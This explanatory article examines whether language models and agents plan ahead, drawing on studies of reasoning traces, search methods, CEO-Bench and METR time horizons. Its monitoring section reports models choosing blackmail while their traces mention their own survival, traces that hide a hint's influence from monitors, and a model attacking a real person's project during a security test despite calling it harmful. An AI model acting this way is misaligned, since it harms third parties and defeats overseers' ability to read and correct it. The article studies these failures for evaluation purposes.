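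Deletion tests can also mislead when the reasoning repeats itself. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing or deleting a single reasoning step rarely matters, because the model can recover the answer from the other steps. Chen and colleagues removed whole groups of paragraphs, so repetition is less likely to explain their result.

### Why a model might write look-ahead it doesn't use

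Chen and colleagues suggest several explanations for the myopia. A transformer may be unable to carry values back through a tree scattered over thousands of tokens of text. It may have learned to respond to obvious threats instead. Or the myopia may be sensible, because a model that loses track of the board after a few imagined moves is better off not relying on them. Jiang and colleagues' result on planning horizons supports this last explanation.

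None of these explains why the models write the look-ahead at all. Chen and colleagues argue that nothing in training discourages it. People find thinking effortful and tend to stop when it no longer helps, but training that rewards only the result does little to remove useless paragraphs from a model's reasoning.

The study covers one game, and its models date from 2025. It also leaves out the proprietary models, whose full traces are hidden.

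### Evidence that more reasoning helps

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 50 computer-generated card games with betting and hidden cards. Because the games are new, no model can have memorized how to play them. Four models played identical deals against the same opponents at both low and high reasoning effort. All four won more chips at high effort, by 0.06 to 0.53 per game, but only the largest gain was statistically significant.

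They also had a language model rate how much planning each of 9,778 reasoning traces contained. More planning was associated with higher winnings in games where the best action depends heavily on later play, where look-ahead should help. This suggests the opposite of Chen and colleagues' result, but it is weaker causal evidence because nobody edited the traces. A model that understands a game well may both plan more and play better.

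In the games that Shadarevian and colleagues could solve exactly, 99.1 percent of the decisions by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were as good as any alternative. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was wider in games where later play matters more. Newer models therefore take later consequences into account better in practice, but we can't tell from the scores whether they do so by search or by better heuristics.

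### Adding a search

Developers don't have to rely on a model to search unprompted. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, put a language model inside a search program. One of their tasks was the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, a solution takes three steps:

1. 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6.
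3. 4 × 6 = 24.

At each step, GPT-4 proposed several possible equations and rated whether the remaining numbers could still make 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program kept the five best partial solutions and continued from those. This solved 74 percent of the puzzles, while keeping only one partial solution at each step solved 45 percent. When GPT-4 wrote out a single line of reasoning instead, it solved 4 percent. About 60 percent of those attempts had already gone wrong at the first equation, with no way to go back.

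GPT-4 is an old model now, but its ratings are certain to affect the answer in this design because the program drops the branches it rates poorly. With Chen and colleagues' traces, it is unclear whether the written reasoning affects the answer.

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) compared running a search outside a language model with running it inside the model. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer on written records of board games. Given a position and a move, the model can write out the next position, list the legal moves and estimate the value of each.

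In external search, a separate program runs Monte Carlo tree search and calls the transformer for each position. No chess engine is used during play. The transformer's estimated chess rating was 2923 without search, 2988 with 100 simulations per move and 3209 with 2,000. These ratings are not adjusted for the extra time search takes. Search also improved the transformer's play in Connect Four and Hex.

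In internal search, the transformer writes the tree itself and then names a move. Schultz and colleagues trained it on trees they had built with game engines, in which the final move follows from values carried back through the branches. It produced trees of the requested depth and breadth 99.6 percent of the time, and it played better with larger trees. In one position it first preferred a losing move, then found the only winning one after writing out the replies.

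Transformers can therefore learn to write a tree and choose well from it. Schultz and colleagues' model was trained on many examples of choices that depended on values deeper in the tree, which may explain why it differs from Chen and colleagues' models. But it was trained only on games, and engines had to supply the correct values. Schultz and colleagues say it is still unclear how to define such values for an ordinary conversation.

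Training can also compress the search into an explanation. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) built QUEEN by connecting Leela's chess network to a small language model. In each round of training, QUEEN explains a position and suggests three promising moves, then explains each of the three resulting positions separately. Another language model merges these explanations into one, and QUEEN learns to write it directly. Seven rounds raised QUEEN's rating from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster on Lichess. The general-purpose models GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro reached 2071 and 2201.

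In play, QUEEN writes one explanation per move and no program searches. Its text reflects searches done in training, as AlphaZero's first impressions do.

### Do models spend reasoning where it is needed?

Reasoning takes time and computation, so a boundedly rational model should write more when the extra text is likely to improve its answer. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, tested this with a puzzle that has a natural measure of difficulty. The model receives a table of trials showing which of several switches were on and whether a light came on. It has to find the two switches that control the light by a logical rule.

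To find which two switches control a light, a model can test each pair against the whole table of trials, or go through the trials one by one and eliminate pairs. Three switches make 3 pairs, but 16 make 120. If the light needs both switches on, a single trial with eight of the 16 switches on and the light lit leaves 28 possible pairs. If the light needs exactly one of the two on, the same trial leaves 64, so elimination is slower.

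The two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-Thinking, mostly tested pairs in the smallest puzzles and moved toward elimination as the number of switches grew. Both used elimination less when the rule made it slow, and Qwen3-Thinking hardly used it in that case. DeepSeek R1's traces also grew in proportion to the number of switches and trials. Hu and colleagues point out that this required no reward for saving computation, and they describe it as resource rationality emerging on its own.

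The change of method is more interesting than the increase in length, which proves little on its own because almost any procedure takes more text when there are more pairs to check. Hu and colleagues also suggest that long traces may reflect the models' difficulty in keeping track of information rather than a decision about how much effort a puzzle deserves.

*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of varied reasoning tasks, found that essentially every model tested reasons longer on harder problems. But models don't always reason for the best length. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that the best length for a set of math problems ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest to 7,500 for the hardest. One model's accuracy fell from 54 percent on traces of 6,000 to 8,000 tokens to 47 percent on traces of 12,000 to 16,000. Some of that drop is probably because harder problems get longer traces, but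 accuracy fell by a similar amount when the researchers forced the model to keep reasoning.

A shared budget is a better test of whether a model plans its reasoning, because tokens spent on one question can't be spent on the next. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models math exams with a single token budget for all the questions and a point value listed for each. The table gives the correlation between the tokens a question received and its position, difficulty or points, on a scale from −1 to 1.

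| Questions in the exam | Later position | Greater difficulty | More points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | +0.33 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −0.38 | +0.26 | +0.04 |
| 20 | −0.48 | +0.11 | +0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in order and ran short of tokens for the later ones. In exams with 20 questions, the five smaller open models did substantial work on 40 percent of the questions on average, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash on 23 percent. Point values made almost no difference. Telling the models to plan their budget spread the effort more evenly but did not direct it to the questions worth more points.

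Fan and colleagues conclude that difficulty affects effort "reactively, not prospectively". A model keeps writing once it starts a hard question, but it doesn't allocate tokens among questions beforehand. This is consistent with Hu and colleagues' results, since they gave their models one puzzle at a time. By Russell and Wefald's standard, a model should compare the gain from another thousand tokens on this question with the gain from spending them on the others, and these models apparently did not.

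### What a monitor can infer from a trace

Companies and researchers monitor reasoning traces for signs of errors or bad intentions. A trace that describes future outcomes shows that the model can describe them. In four-in-a-row, the first moves listed in the trace also helped predict the model's choice. Concluding that the model chose a move because of a consequence five steps later requires other evidence.

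A model can make a good choice even when the reasoning it writes alongside is wrong. When Bhaskar and colleagues tested QUEEN on ordinary chess positions, its first move was sound 97.1 percent of the time, but its full predicted line of play was free of mistakes only 66.6 percent of the time. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, the figures were 89.0 and 63.0 percent. Nagar and Tan's tic-tac-toe model also chose optimal moves while misdescribing the board.

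In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured how often models give correct answers with invalid reasoning traces, using artificial math problems where a program can check every step. They trained small models only on correct solutions. On the hardest problems, 31.6 percent of the correct answers came with an invalid trace, and more than half of those traces had no errors in form or arithmetic. These traces used the wrong quantities, an error that a quick reading could easily miss.

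Even a trace that doesn't make sense can help a model. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on solutions after shuffling the words in a tenth of the sentences. None of its traces passed the checks, yet it answered about as accurately as the model trained on clean solutions. These models had only 124 million parameters and no other training, so the percentages may not carry over to large models. Still, the result shows that a trace can help a model and also mislead a person who reads it as an argument.

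Written reasoning may also omit influences that affect the choice. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, and selected the reasoning traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved the opening sentences of these traces into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The hint had affected many small steps, none of which would have looked suspicious to a monitor.

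Stated motives can mislead too. In the blackmail scenario, some traces contained sentences about the model's own survival, but removing that idea had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Removing sentences that laid out the plan had a larger effect. A monitor that finds a harmful plan in a trace should therefore take it seriously, even if the stated motive is unreliable.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that whether a trace reflects the model's computation and whether a monitor can use it are separate questions. In one experiment, three OpenAI models judged another model's analyses of possible security flaws in code. They saw the code, the trace, the final answer and the correct answer. Their majority verdict matched the human label 42 percent of the time, while always answering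 "correct" would have matched 53 percent. Across analyses by three models, the judges identified only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones. A faithful trace would not have helped the judges, because they already had the information they needed.

In another experiment, a monitor correctly identified the cases where an authority's hint had changed a model's answer. But a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success is no evidence that the written reasoning was useful.

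Inference is even harder when a model returns only a summary of its reasoning. Li and colleagues note that a summary can leave out doubts and changes of mind, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Thirteen entrants in the four-in-a-row tournament return only summaries, so an outsider can't see which moves those models considered and dropped.

Changing the problem can provide evidence without a written trace, as with the lookup program in the A/B problem. If a model picks Q in the example above, an investigator can look for a similar position where P and Q look just as good at first, but one reply to Q now leads to −6. A model that takes the replies into account should switch to P, whatever it writes.

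## Testing how an agent handles delayed consequences

Changing one reply to Q is a good test of foresight because it matters only to a player who considers replies. Any such test needs a case where foresight and a shortcut lead to different choices. These cases are uncommon in ordinary use because a useful shortcut usually leads to the same choice as foresight.

### Changing a payment before the agent reaches it

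In the A/B problem, A gives a reward of 5 now and up to 2 later, while B gives 2 now and up to 9 later, so an agent with enough practice chooses B. A tester then tells the agent that the 9 is now 0 and has it choose again before it can try the new version. An agent that works backward from the later rewards switches to A immediately, while one that acts on cached values keeps choosing B until it has had more training.

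Psychologists developed the revaluation test with rats. In the early 1980s Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food, then made the rats ill after eating that food somewhere else. Back at the lever, the rats pressed less, although pressing had never been followed by illness. The lever gave no food during the test, so the rats could not learn the new value of pressing by trying it. Adams later found that rats with much longer training kept pressing.

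Choosing A after one announcement is weak evidence that an agent plans ahead, because a myopic agent would choose A after any announcement, and another agent might avoid any option it receives bad news about. Comparing an agent's choices across several announcements can distinguish these possibilities.

| Announcement | Best first choice (totals) | Myopic rule | Cached values | "Drop an option after bad news" |
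|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | B (11 to 7) | A | B | B |
| The 9 becomes 6 | B (8 to 7) | A | B | A |
| The 9 becomes 4 | A (7 to 6) | A | B | A |
| The 9 becomes 0 | A (7 to 2) | A | B | A |
| The 2 after A becomes 7 | A (12 to 11) | A | B | B |

Each shortcut gets at least two rows wrong, and an agent that guesses gets all five right only one time in 32.

Passing the test shows that later payments affect an agent's first choice, but not how. A network trained on thousands of versions might have learned to add two numbers from the table, which is nearly all that look-ahead involves in a problem this small. Deeper trees are more informative because a procedure that works backward through a tree can handle six steps as well as two, while a formula learned for two steps will probably fail at six.

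### The two-step task

People often have to learn payoffs from experience, so nobody can simply announce a change. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced a test for this situation in 2011. In simplified form, a person chooses A or B and then enters one of two rooms. A leads to room 1 seventy percent of the time and to room 2 otherwise, and B does the reverse. Each room offers another choice that may pay a reward, and the chances of a reward change slowly over time.

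Suppose the person has just chosen A. The table shows which way the last round pushes the next choice.

| Last round | Agent that caches a value for A | Agent that uses the map of rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1, reward | Repeat A | Repeat A |
| Room 1, no reward | Switch to B | Switch to B |
| Room 2, reward | Repeat A | Switch to B |
| Room 2, no reward | Switch to B | Repeat A |

The agents differ only after the unusual trip to room 2. A reward there raises the cached value of A, because A came before it. An agent that uses the map credits room 2 instead, so it favors B, which is the better way to get back there. Daw and colleagues found a mixture of both patterns in people.

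The mixture is hard to interpret. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed in 2015 that an agent could produce the planner's pattern with a stored rule such as "after a reward in room 2, choose B". Conversely, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported in 2020 that people who plan with a mistaken idea of how the task works can look as if they partly rely on cached values. When people received fuller instructions, they chose mostly as a planner would.

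### Ruling out other explanations

Language models are also harder to test because their training data includes descriptions of these experiments. A model could reproduce a planner's pattern of choices on the two-step task from those descriptions, without planning. It may also choose a delayed reward because waiting is usually the better choice in stories and puzzles. To control for this bias, a tester can make the immediate option best in half the problems, so that a model that always waits scores 50 percent.

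To control for wording, the tester can keep the numbers the same and swap the labels, reverse the order of the options, or replace the payments with harvests or battery charge. If the model's choices change with the wording, it isn't responding only to the payments. The tester should also keep the wording the same and change one number, as in the A/B table.

An agent can't plan for a reward it can't know about. Before calling a choice myopic, the tester should ask the model what B leads to, and offer it the second choice alone to see whether it takes the 9. Each check should be in a separate conversation, because asking about a consequence may prompt the model to consider it. The instructions must also make clear that only the total counts. Otherwise, taking A might be a sensible response to uncertainty about the later reward.

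### Step-by-step choice against look-ahead

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested foresight on a larger scale. In their main experiments, a language model answers questions by moving through a network of linked facts. To find where a film's director was born, for example, it might go from the film to the director and then to a city. Each question comes with a part of the network that contains a correct route, so the model has the facts it needs.

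The researchers kept the model fixed and varied how it chose links. In the single-step method, the model rates the available links and follows the best one. Beam search keeps several partial routes but ranks them by the same ratings. Look-ahead simulates some of what follows each link before choosing.

The proposed remedy, FLARE, is a form of Monte Carlo tree search that usually searches three steps ahead. A language model proposes links to consider and scores whole simulated routes by comparing them with one another. FLARE passes these scores back to the first link of each route, takes one step, and searches again from the new position.

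The researchers also built traps, which are highly rated links that lead to bad parts of the network. This table gives accuracy on the hardest of three question sets, averaged over four models and two agent designs.

| Method | Took the trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
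| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Look-ahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

An intervention supports the researchers' explanation. When they forced the agent to start with a correct link, all the methods they compared did equally well, and when they forced it to start with the trap, all of them failed. The first choice therefore accounts for much of the difference between the methods. FLARE's remaining errors came mostly from exploring too little, going in loops or stopping too early.

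With FLARE, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 beat GPT-4o, which chose step by step, in five of six comparisons and was 0.1 points behind in the other. However, both models are from 2024, and the network of facts is an unusually simple environment, with no chance events or hidden information.

Wang and colleagues also used ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent completes chores by issuing text commands. A standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting succeeded 61.3 percent of the time, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8 percent. But an agent trained with reinforcement learning, which also reasoned before acting, reached 77.4 percent without a search program. If the two agents are otherwise comparable, training can provide most of the benefit of search. This fits poorly with the paper's broader claim that better reasoning, even from reinforcement learning, is not enough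 for long-range planning.

### What the worst case proves

That claim also rests on mathematical proofs that construct problems to exploit the agent's weakness. Suppose an agent rates option A above option B. The designer makes A lead to nothing and B lead to a reward of M on the next step. The agent takes A and misses M, which can be as large as the designer likes. Beam search fails in the same way. If it keeps ten routes, the designer adds eleven worthless options rated above the good one, and the search immediately drops the good one. An agent that looks one step further finds M.

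The argument assumes that the ratings contain no information about the future. Training can produce ratings that do, such as the cached values of 7 for A and 11 for B, and an agent that greedily follows such values chooses optimally if they are accurate. The proofs therefore apply to a language model only to the extent that it ignores later consequences when judging the next step. The high rate of trap choices is evidence that this often happened in the networks of facts, but it doesn't show that step-by-step reasoning must always have this flaw.

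Look-ahead has a worst case too, if it stops after a fixed number of steps. Wang and colleagues proved that for some problems

loss ≥ R × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

Here H is the number of steps in the whole problem, k is the number of rewards the agent counts when it looks ahead, and R is the largest possible single reward. The brackets mean rounding down. With 21 steps and a look-ahead of four, the agent can lose at least 4R. Extending the look-ahead to nine lowers this figure to 2R. (In the proof that one extra step is enough to find M, the paper counts differently, and k = 1 includes the next reward as well as the immediate one.)

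The proof of the bound divides the problem into stretches of k + 1 steps. Each stretch begins with a choice between two paths that give no reward for k steps. On the last step, one path gives a reward of R and the other still gives none. The agent sees a total of zero for both paths, so its step-by-step ratings break the tie, and the proof sets those ratings to favor the wrong path every time.

The agent in the proof assigns zero value to everything beyond its cut-off. If it broke ties at random, it would collect half the rewards on average. An evaluation function that detected any early sign of the reward could eliminate the loss.

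In another respect, the bound understates the possible loss. Suppose the first choice is irreversible, and the better path yields no reward for four steps and then R on each of the remaining 17. An agent that counts only the first four rewards can lose 17R instead of 4R.

Worst-case results are informative when someone might design a problem to exploit the agent. For example, a fraudster who knows that a purchasing agent considers only the next month of payments can put the large fee in month two. Worst-case results also matter when one irreversible mistake would be unacceptable. They are a poor guide to average performance, since most long problems give some early signs of how they will end.

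The proof also gives a way to measure how far an agent looks ahead. A tester can place the deciding reward two, three, four and more steps away, with no earlier hint of it, and find the distance at which the agent's choices become no better than chance. Longer problems also give an agent more chances to lose track, so the tester should include equally long problems in which the deciding reward comes early.

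### CEO-Bench: running a company for 500 days

Real consequences are often delayed, uncertain and mixed up with one another. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates this by having a language model run a fictional software company for 500 days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The score is the company's cash at the end, and the simulation stops early if the company goes bankrupt.

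The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research, negotiates with large customers and posts on social media. It does this by writing code that uses 34 tools and a database of 19 tables. Spending reduces cash immediately, but its effects on revenue, research and reputation can arrive weeks later. The agent never directly sees how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay. It has to infer both from cancellations, complaints and sales, while competitors keep raising customers' expectations.

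Sixteen models each played three times. These are some of the results.

| Player | Bankrupt runs | Cash after best run |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | not reported | $15.76 million |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.63 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.31 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.40 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $0.37 million |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | $0.08 million |
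| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $0.03 million |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 | bankrupt by day 59 |

Only three of the sixteen models finished any run with more money than they started with, and none beat the simple rule. That rule keeps prices and usage limits fixed, concentrates advertising and product development on a few customer groups, and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. It doesn't use a language model or forecast anything. Chen and colleagues estimate the maximum possible earnings at very roughly $2.2 billion, so the rule is far from optimal too. The sixteen models don't include the strongest ones of late 2026.

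The comparison favors the rule, because the researchers tried many settings in the simulator and reported the best one. Those trials showed the delayed consequences of each setting, so the rule didn't need to look ahead when it ran with the best one. The models had to work out how the market behaved while their money was running out. The result shows that a system can do well over 500 days without looking ahead when it acts, as the lookup program can on the A/B problem. It doesn't show that the models were myopic.

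Other experiments suggest that delay is only part of the difficulty. When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, every model they tested still finished below its starting cash. Some may have invested in growth that had no time to pay off, which would also be a planning mistake, but with a much nearer deadline. Removing the competitors made the task significantly easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so adapting to change seems to be a large part of the challenge.

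At the start of each simulated week, the program running the agent cleared the model's context except for its instructions and a memory file that the model could edit. The model had to write a plan down to carry it into the next week, so if the company drifts, poor notes may be the cause.

The more successful agents showed signs of foresight. On day 469 of its best run, Claude Fable 5 wrote code to forecast its cash through the final weeks under several assumptions about how many customers would leave. The researchers also had every agent predict its cash four weeks ahead. During the first four weeks, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three of the weakest models. These two also used the word "if" more often in their notes, which the researchers treat as a measure of planning. The measure is crude because a more cautious or talkative writer would also use the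 word more.

The day-500 deadline may have shaped the strategies, because customers who remain at the end add nothing to the score. GPT-5.6 Sol gradually let its customer base shrink to nothing by day 420 and still finished with the second-highest cash. Running the company down like this can be sensible in the simulation, even though it could be disastrous for a real business.

### METR's time horizon measures something else

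The best-known measure of performance on long tasks is METR's "time horizon", which is easy to confuse with how far ahead an agent looks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people as they complete software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length, measured by how long people take, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

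METR finds this point by fitting a curve to the results, which has this general form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has a 50 percent chance of completing a two-hour task, 80 percent for a half-hour task and 20 percent for an eight-hour task. Its 80 percent time horizon is therefore half an hour.

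METR's measure expresses a task's difficulty as the time a person needs to complete it. The model's own working time is usually shorter, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The measure also doesn't show how far ahead the model looks. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems, so nobody could plan all the repairs in advance. An agent that responds well to each error message might finish without ever thinking beyond the next repair. A chess puzzle may take a person only one minute but require looking five moves ahead.

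Time horizons are now hard to measure for the newest models. When METR (2026) expanded its collection of tasks in January, it acknowledged that the collection still had relatively few tasks these models could not do. It has since warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, has an 80 percent time horizon of about four hours, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam also cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours that puts the strongest available models at 30 to 40 hours.

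METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, for instance, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The value of a new evaluation becomes clear only later and is hard to check automatically, so training can't easily reward good designs.

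Agents succeed less often at everyday research work than the longest time horizons might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

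Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. These figures are not directly comparable with METR's, because the companies' tasks are messier and their own experts may do them faster than METR's contractors would.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the rate of doubling changed by less than 10 percent under every variation of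 the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is thus better supported than any single model's time horizon, and neither measures look-ahead.

### Tokens can buy look-ahead, or just more attempts

A model that reasons in writing can't look far ahead if it runs out of tokens, so a low score may be due to its token budget. Before publishing a result, METR checks whether each model had enough tokens. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, extra tokens hardly helped the single-step method, helped beam search and simple look-ahead only up to a point, and kept helping FLARE.

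A test result depends on the agent's token budget and tools as well as its model. FLARE reached 74.9 percent accuracy with about 21,000 tokens, but needed 61,000 to do equally well without the step that limits which links it considers. In CEO-Bench, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took fewer turns per simulated day and earned less when they ran inside their makers' coding tools instead of the researchers' own simple program.

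A model that does better with more tokens may be looking ahead, or it may just be making more attempts or checking its work. To separate these, a tester can give the same number of tokens to many independent short attempts and to one search, and see which does better on problems where a choice that looks good at first causes failure later.

### Stating a consequence and acting on it

An agent can describe a consequence correctly and still choose as if it did not matter. Suppose a model attacks a real software project on the internet during a cybersecurity test. The testers replay the scenario many times and tell the model that the project belongs to a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacks just as often, even though, when asked separately, it says that such an attack would be harmful.

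This case resembles the revaluation test in that new information makes the outcome worse but the choice stays the same. The model can evidently represent the harm, so a lack of foresight is an unlikely explanation. It may give the harm too little weight compared with finishing the task, or fail to use its information about the harm when choosing an action. It may also treat what the testers tell it as false. If a newer model attacked less often but also stated more often that it was being tested, the improvement would be hard to interpret, because the model might act differently when it treated the target as real.

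The distinction also applies when no one is at risk. The CEO-Bench agents had to submit cash forecasts, but even accurate forecasts may not have influenced their spending. A tester could change a forecast in the agent's notes without changing the company's accounts, then see whether the agent cuts its costs. This is similar to the deletion tests on reasoning traces, but the tester changes a prediction instead of removing it.

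### Reading the results

Most of the results above have more than one explanation, and a further test can usually narrow them down.

| Test result | Possible explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps B after hearing that the 9 is now 0 | It uses cached values, or it missed or disbelieved the announcement | Ask separately what B now pays, and offer the second choice alone |
| The agent switches to A | It looks ahead, or it avoids anything with bad news attached | Lower the 9 to 6, so that B is still best |
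| It passes in familiar wording but fails in new wording | It memorized the problem, or the new wording is confusing | Use several wordings with the same numbers, then one wording with new numbers |
| It passes at two steps but fails at six | Its look-ahead stops early, or it loses track in long problems | Keep six steps and move the deciding payment near the start |
| It improves with more tokens | It looks further ahead, or it makes more attempts | Compare one search with many short attempts at equal cost |
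| It completes tasks that take people many hours | It plans, or it responds well to feedback at each step | Withhold feedback until an irreversible choice is over |
| It loses money in a long simulation | It is myopic, misjudges hidden facts, or forgets its plan | Reveal the hidden facts, and separately give it its full history |
| It describes a harm and causes it anyway | It gives the harm little weight, doubts that it is real, or doesn't connect it to the action | Vary the size of the harm and the evidence that it is real, one at a time |

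## How a system without foresight can still steer the future

A system without foresight can still have effects that look planned if some process tries many variants and keeps the ones that turn out well. Bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic this way. They don't anticipate the drug, but those that happen to survive it multiply.

Suppose a video service tests 20 versions of its ranking formula, which differ at random in the weight they give to each kind of video. Each version serves its own group of users for a month. The company then drops the versions that brought back the fewest users, makes slightly altered copies of the rest, and repeats the test. If people return to see how a story ends, versions that favor the first episode of a series will gradually replace the others, even though the formula still scores one video at a time and makes no predictions about the following week.

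Even if each version learned only from immediate clicks, the monthly comparison would extend the system's horizon, so that horizon couldn't reliably be inferred from the training code alone. This can happen by accident, or companies can arrange it on purpose. Rastogi and colleagues, for example, propose training a family of rankers on plentiful short-term feedback, then using scarcer long-term feedback to learn when to use each ranker.

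### Incentives that a change in training can reveal

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied the accidental case in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate by modeling its users better or by making them easier to predict. The second route is an auto-induced distributional shift, in which a system's own outputs change its later inputs.

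In their terms, an incentive is present if some behavior would improve the system's score. It is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behavior more often than by chance. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. A recommender might score better if its least predictable users left, so the incentive to drive them away is present. If the recommender learns only from the current click, that incentive is not normally revealed to it.

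Krueger and colleagues built two small tests to see which training methods reveal such incentives. In the first, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Guessing just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error each round, so over many rounds it lowers the total error if the first number's variance is larger than 0.25. The system passes if it ignores this trick and keeps guessing zero.

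In the second test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. The agent trains with a discount factor of zero, so it should defect, and it passes the test if it does.

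Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed, although nobody had changed what each one was learning to maximize.

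Agents cooperated partly because each comparison reflected the effects of earlier choices. But they sometimes cooperated even when they were compared after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it is usually collecting the benefit when it is compared.

The same correlation can mislead a single learner, so a discount factor of zero does not guarantee myopic behavior. In three of five runs, an agent that stored a value for each move and updated it from the immediate reward kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so most of its cooperation followed cooperation, which pays 0, and most of its defection followed defection, which pays −0.5.

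Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. Each learner moves to a different copy of the environment after every round, so another learner gets the benefit of its cooperation. This reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests. The main exception was small populations with very frequent comparisons, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

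Context swapping did not work in a simulated news recommender. In the simulation, showing users an article increases their interest in its topic, and users return more often if the top article suits them. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60 percent, apparently because weaker ones couldn't respond to the incentive. Removing the incentive would still leave some of the change, because every recommendation strengthens an interest.

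These are toy experiments, but developers routinely train several versions of a model and release the one with the best score. If the score depends on what people do after using the model for a while, choosing the version this way can favor effects that none of the versions was trained to produce.

### Recommenders that change what users want

In the news simulation, only the comparison between learners extended the horizon. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a recommender that trains directly on later rewards. It made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and was rewarded for clicks. A strongly left-wing user starts out clicking on 40 percent of left-wing articles and 10 percent of the others. Each article from the opposing side makes users more likely to click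 on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75 percent.

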